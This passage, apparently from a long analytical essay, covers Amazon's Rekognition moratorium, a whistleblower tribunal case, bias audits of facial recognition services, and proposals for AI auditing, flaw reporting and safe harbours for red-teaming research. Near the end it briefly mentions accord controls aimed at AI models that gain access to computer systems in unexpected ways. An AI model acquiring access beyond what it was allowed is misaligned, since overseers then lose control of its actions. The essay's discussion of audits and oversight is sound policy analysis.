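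According to documents from the case, Britain's Police National Database had run Amazon's facial recognition against millions of mugshots. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* said the outlet had received the documents but could not verify them. If true, the claim would be hard to reconcile even with the narrow wording, unless the searches were for missing people. The outlet also warned that some passages in the documents treat AWS and Rekognition as one product, although customers can buy other AWS services without Rekognition. Biometric Update's later article *Amazon firm* cited *Financial Times* reporting that British police kept and used Rekognition after the announcement, and noted that Amazon had never publicly promised to deactivate accounts police already held.

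Amazon argued in tribunal documents that a self-imposed moratorium is not a legal obligation, according to ID Tech Wire's *Amazon illegally sold facial recognition to Russia claims former employee*. This matters in a whistleblowing case because British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including breaches of a legal obligation. It is also an awkward argument for a company that wants the public to rely on its promise. An AWS spokesman then told Biometric Update that the company had not breached the moratorium.

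In June 2024 a judge refused each side's request to throw out the other's case, according to Employment Tribunals' *Mr C Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEASARL UK Branch*. A tribunal also struck out claims by Forrest because he had missed a deadline for completing a list of the issues in dispute. On 10 June 2025 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was an error of law, because the tribunal had not first considered whether a fair trial was still possible, according to Cloisters' *EAT sets key precedents on striking out for non-compliance*, an account by his barrister's chambers. None of these procedural rulings settled whether police had used Rekognition in breach of the moratorium, and an employment tribunal does not have to settle that, because the case is about how Amazon treated Forrest.

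*Amazon Web Services Manager Loses Whistleblowing Claim* (Beaver, November 2025) reports that a tribunal ruled against a former senior account manager at AWS, the job Forrest had held. The manager alleged that AWS had ousted him for raising a conflict of interest in its handling of a separate employment dispute, and the tribunal found this "not well-founded". The summary does not name the claimant, who may be Forrest, and the allegation it describes does not concern police use of Rekognition.

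### The position in 2026

The AWS service terms dated 11 May 2026 still include the moratorium, nearly five years after its original end date. The clause still covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations and exempts missing-person cases, and it has no expiry date.

Congress has not supplied the general rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. In September 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reported a new attempt to pass a bill that would require explicit authorization from Congress for federal biometric systems. Such a law would cover the FBI, which Amazon's promise may not cover.

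## What the case teaches about auditing AI products

Without a general federal law, outsiders do much of the checking of products like Rekognition, with no right of access and no power to order repairs. Raji and Buolamwini thought publicity could make up for some of this if auditors used it in a particular way.

### Naming several competitors

Some earlier auditors had withheld the names of the companies they tested, and others had named only one. Raji and Buolamwini argued that anonymity leaves the public with no company to pressure, and that a company tested alone does not have to worry about how its rivals respond. If an audit names several competitors and one of them fixes its product, the rest must follow or look worse to the same customers.

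After Gender Shades, IBM released a new version of its service in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, had the highest overall error rates of the five services in August 2018. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had been much more effective at reducing disparities in the products it targeted than in others.

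The data cannot prove that. A simple estimate of the effect would be

effect of naming = (fall in error at named companies) − (fall in error at unnamed companies)

The second term is missing because nobody had run Amazon's or Kairos's service on the PPB in 2017. IBM improved least of the named companies, by 17.7 points. To match that, Kairos would have had to start at an error rate of about 40%, which is plausible given that IBM started at 34.7%. Amazon would have had to start at about 49%, roughly as bad as guessing. So Amazon probably improved less than the named companies did, but Kairos may have improved as much as IBM.

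Even with the missing figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of publicly naming companies. The first three companies received a private warning as well as bad publicity, and the auditors had chosen them partly for their market share. IBM had new results ready when Gender Shades was published, so the warning and the prospect of publication may have been enough to make it act.

### Warning a company before publishing

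The warning was part of what Raji and Buolamwini call coordinated bias disclosure, in which auditors tell a company about a bias finding privately and give it time to respond before naming it publicly. They took the idea from computer security, where a researcher who finds a security flaw in a program tells its maker, waits while the maker checks and repairs it, and then publishes. CERT, a computer emergency response organization, promotes a strict version of this procedure.

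Buolamwini and Gebru documented the errors in May 2017 and sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii on 19 December, with the companies' names removed. The companies had 52 days before *The New York Times* named them on 9 February 2018. At the public release, Buolamwini also presented IBM's own results for its updated service. Megvii seems to have engaged less than the others with the findings, at least in English, but its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most. So a company's public reply is a poor guide to whether it will fix the product.

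The comparison with computer security is imperfect. Keeping a security hole secret until the maker repairs it protects users from attackers who could exploit it. But a biased classifier does harm without any attacker, and customers keep relying on it while the auditors wait to publish. The better reason for waiting is that the company may find a mistake in the audit, or may choose to announce a repair instead of publicly disputing the findings.

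It is unclear whether Amazon got a similar warning. A published log of who sent what, and when, would have shown this and helped to settle which side declined to talk. Early notice of the results could also have reduced the argument about versions, since the two months between Amazon's update and the paper were enough time to run the portraits again and publish both sets of figures. Early notice only works with a willing company, since a hostile one can use the response period to prepare its attack.

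### Narrow audits and narrow repairs

Raji and Buolamwini soon returned to Amazon's product with a wider test. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) assembled CelebSET, photographs of 80 celebrities split equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. They chose ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. In October 2019 they ran five tasks on the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, an image recognition company that no earlier audit had covered. They counted an age estimate as correct if it was within eight years.

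The gaps in the table are the differences, in percentage points, between each service's best and worst subgroups.

| Task | Amazon's overall accuracy | Amazon's gap | Microsoft's gap | Clarifai's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.75% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 19.10 |
| Age | 58.40% | 29.10 | 29.47 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 87.25% | 6.71 | 3.90 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 94.16% | 9.75 | 8.02 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 99.25% | 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.50 |

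Amazon's gender result works out at about four mistakes in 1,600 pictures. This is good outside evidence that Rekognition had improved since August 2018, as Wood said it had. But celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than parliamentary portraits, and some may have been in Amazon's training data. Publicity cannot explain all of the improvement, because Amazon made the first of its two updates to gender labels before the audit was published.

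In age classification, Amazon still did best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women, with a gap nearly as large as the one the 2018 test had found for gender. Raji and colleagues suggested that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. Clarifai's results give this some support, because its gap was larger for gender than for age, while the two companies whose gender labels auditors had already criticised had larger gaps for age.

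I think this explanation is plausible but not established. Estimating an age is harder than choosing between two labels, and without earlier age results, we can't tell whether Amazon had improved on that task too. Each subgroup also had only 20 people. The lighter-skinned women averaged 32 years old and the darker-skinned men 41, so some of the gaps may reflect age rather than skin colour or gender.

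A company can also fit its product to the benchmark, improving its score on the test pictures without doing much better on other faces. Unlike the PPB, which the auditors had kept private until after the 2018 run, CelebSET came from a public collection. Raji and colleagues expected it to become obsolete as companies trained on the same images. Auditors can hold back new photographs, but then outsiders cannot check them. Punke made a similar complaint about the tests of Rekognition.

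Several bills at the time would have made audits a condition for accrediting facial recognition or for a moratorium. Raji and colleagues opposed this because they thought a bad result can be reason to halt a product, but doing well on one benchmark is not enough to justify deploying it.

Fixing a problem that an audit finds can cause new harm. IBM's chief research scientist told O'Brien that the company's relationship with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million faces, Diversity in Faces. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had uploaded them under licences that allow reuse. Neither these users nor the people in the pictures had agreed to have them used in a facial recognition dataset. An audit that reveals a shortage of darker-skinned faces gives companies a reason to collect more of them, so the people the audit was meant to help can lose privacy.

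Auditors also have trouble getting consent from the people whose pictures they use. Raji and colleagues had no practical way to ask the celebrities in CelebSET for consent. Their source had fewer pictures of Black people, so balancing the set made each of those pictures twice as likely to be included as a picture of a white person.

### What auditors should report and companies should allow

In a later version of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini accepted that future audits need to consider confidence thresholds. This need not cost much. If a service returns a score with each label, auditors can calculate the results at every threshold from a single run. For each subgroup and threshold t, they could report two figures:

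wrong(t) = wrong labels scoring at least t ÷ all faces in the subgroup

unanswered(t) = (faces scoring below t + faces not detected) ÷ all faces in the subgroup

If an audit reports both how often a product answers wrongly and how often it gives no answer, readers can see whether a higher threshold lowers the first figure mainly by raising the second. If the auditors had published both figures for Rekognition at 99%, Wood could not have complained about a missing threshold. Readers could also have seen whether Amazon's recommended setting left darker-skinned women without an answer more often than other people.

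The version and date matter because the company has to reproduce the problem before it can fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found that developers want to know the model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it. Most of the reporting forms in the study had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to open-ended answers.

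In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that every finding should come with the conditions under which it holds, and expire when those conditions no longer hold. Under that rule, the 31% error rate would have expired when Amazon changed its gender model. Only the company knows exactly which model is behind a cloud service, so if it calls a finding outdated, it should keep the old model available for comparison.

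Auditors also need access to the product. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the audit that included it. According to Raji and colleagues, these restrictions rightly stop developers from using a flawed product, but they also make it harder to test a product that large customers may still be using. Rekognition was much easier to test, as the ACLU had shown by cheaply running photos of members of Congress through it. Cloud companies could usefully commit to keeping ordinary access open to auditors and letting them publish what they find.

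### Legal protection and the limits of a letter

An auditor who breaks a company's terms of service can lose the account or face a lawsuit. Raji and Buolamwini's method kept that risk low, and Amazon responded with blog posts and press statements. Even so, in June 2019 Buolamwini told the House science committee about "corporate hostility" towards her research, and asked government and universities to protect the autonomy of such work.

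The researchers' letter helped because its signatories could judge the method and had reputations of their own. But it came about two months after Wood's post, and a less well-connected auditor could not count on a Turing Award winner's signature. A letter also cannot reopen a closed account, pay for a lawyer, or remove the less visible pressure that Shayne Longpre, a lead author on *FLARE-AI*, described in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. He said researchers worry about losing access to their accounts and hurting their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

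Longpre's proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish research that meets agreed standards of good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms prohibit outside safety research on their generative AI, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates called for such protection in March 2024. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. However, a lawyer at HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". An audit of gender labels is a doubtful case because it looks for unequal errors rather than a way to break in.

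In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour that its customers can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. These promises cover only systems that the company owns or controls.

Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, but only if the researchers disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. They warn against blanket immunity, which could leave nobody liable for a harm that an audit should have caught.

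If Amazon had adopted a safe harbour in 2018, Raji and Buolamwini would have had less reason to fear losing their account or being sued. Wood could still have published his post, and he should have been free to, because companies need to be able to dispute findings they believe are wrong. The protection would matter more for audits that researchers are too afraid to attempt, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

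### A common channel for reporting flaws

*FLARE-AI* describes a system of the same name for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and built a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The person who finds a flaw can download the report or send it to several developers, flaw databases and security bodies at once. The form accepts any kind of AI flaw, including undesirable effects that involve no attacker, so an auditor could use it to report a biased gender classifier.

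In 2018 the auditors could have used a system like this to send their findings to all five companies in one submission. It would also have given Amazon's engineers the details they needed to repeat the test, and made it harder to dispute what the company had received. But using it is voluntary, and a report does not oblige a company to reply or fix the problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Amazon would still have decided what the public learned about its response, so the auditors would still have needed to publish their findings.

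### Auditors with inside access

Yoshua Bengio, the best-known signatory of the 2019 letter, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage and others. The paper argues that tests of public products are valuable but insufficient, and that independent auditors need secure access to a company's records, its staff and the inner workings of its models. An auditor with that access could have checked Amazon's own test of gender labels, something outsiders could not do. But the proposal is for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, so it does not cover Rekognition, which is a specialised product.

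A weaker version of the idea is now under way. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Under it, an external auditor assesses whether each company's internal controls work, and a committee of the company's own board then evaluates the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

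Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The minimum standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

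The accord would have done little for the Rekognition dispute. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon did not sign it, although Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. The accord also sets no penalties. The controls described in December concern models that gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways, not unequal error rates. An auditor who reports to a company's board does not give police departments, or the people they search for, a result they can check.

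Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits before buying frontier AI, especially for high-stakes work such as health and defence, which comes closer to what the dispute lacked. If the same rule had applied to police software, the Washington County sheriff's office could not have bought Rekognition without an audit. A useful audit would have had to test face matching on mugshots, at the settings deputies used, and report errors for each group. Neither Amazon nor its critics published such a test.
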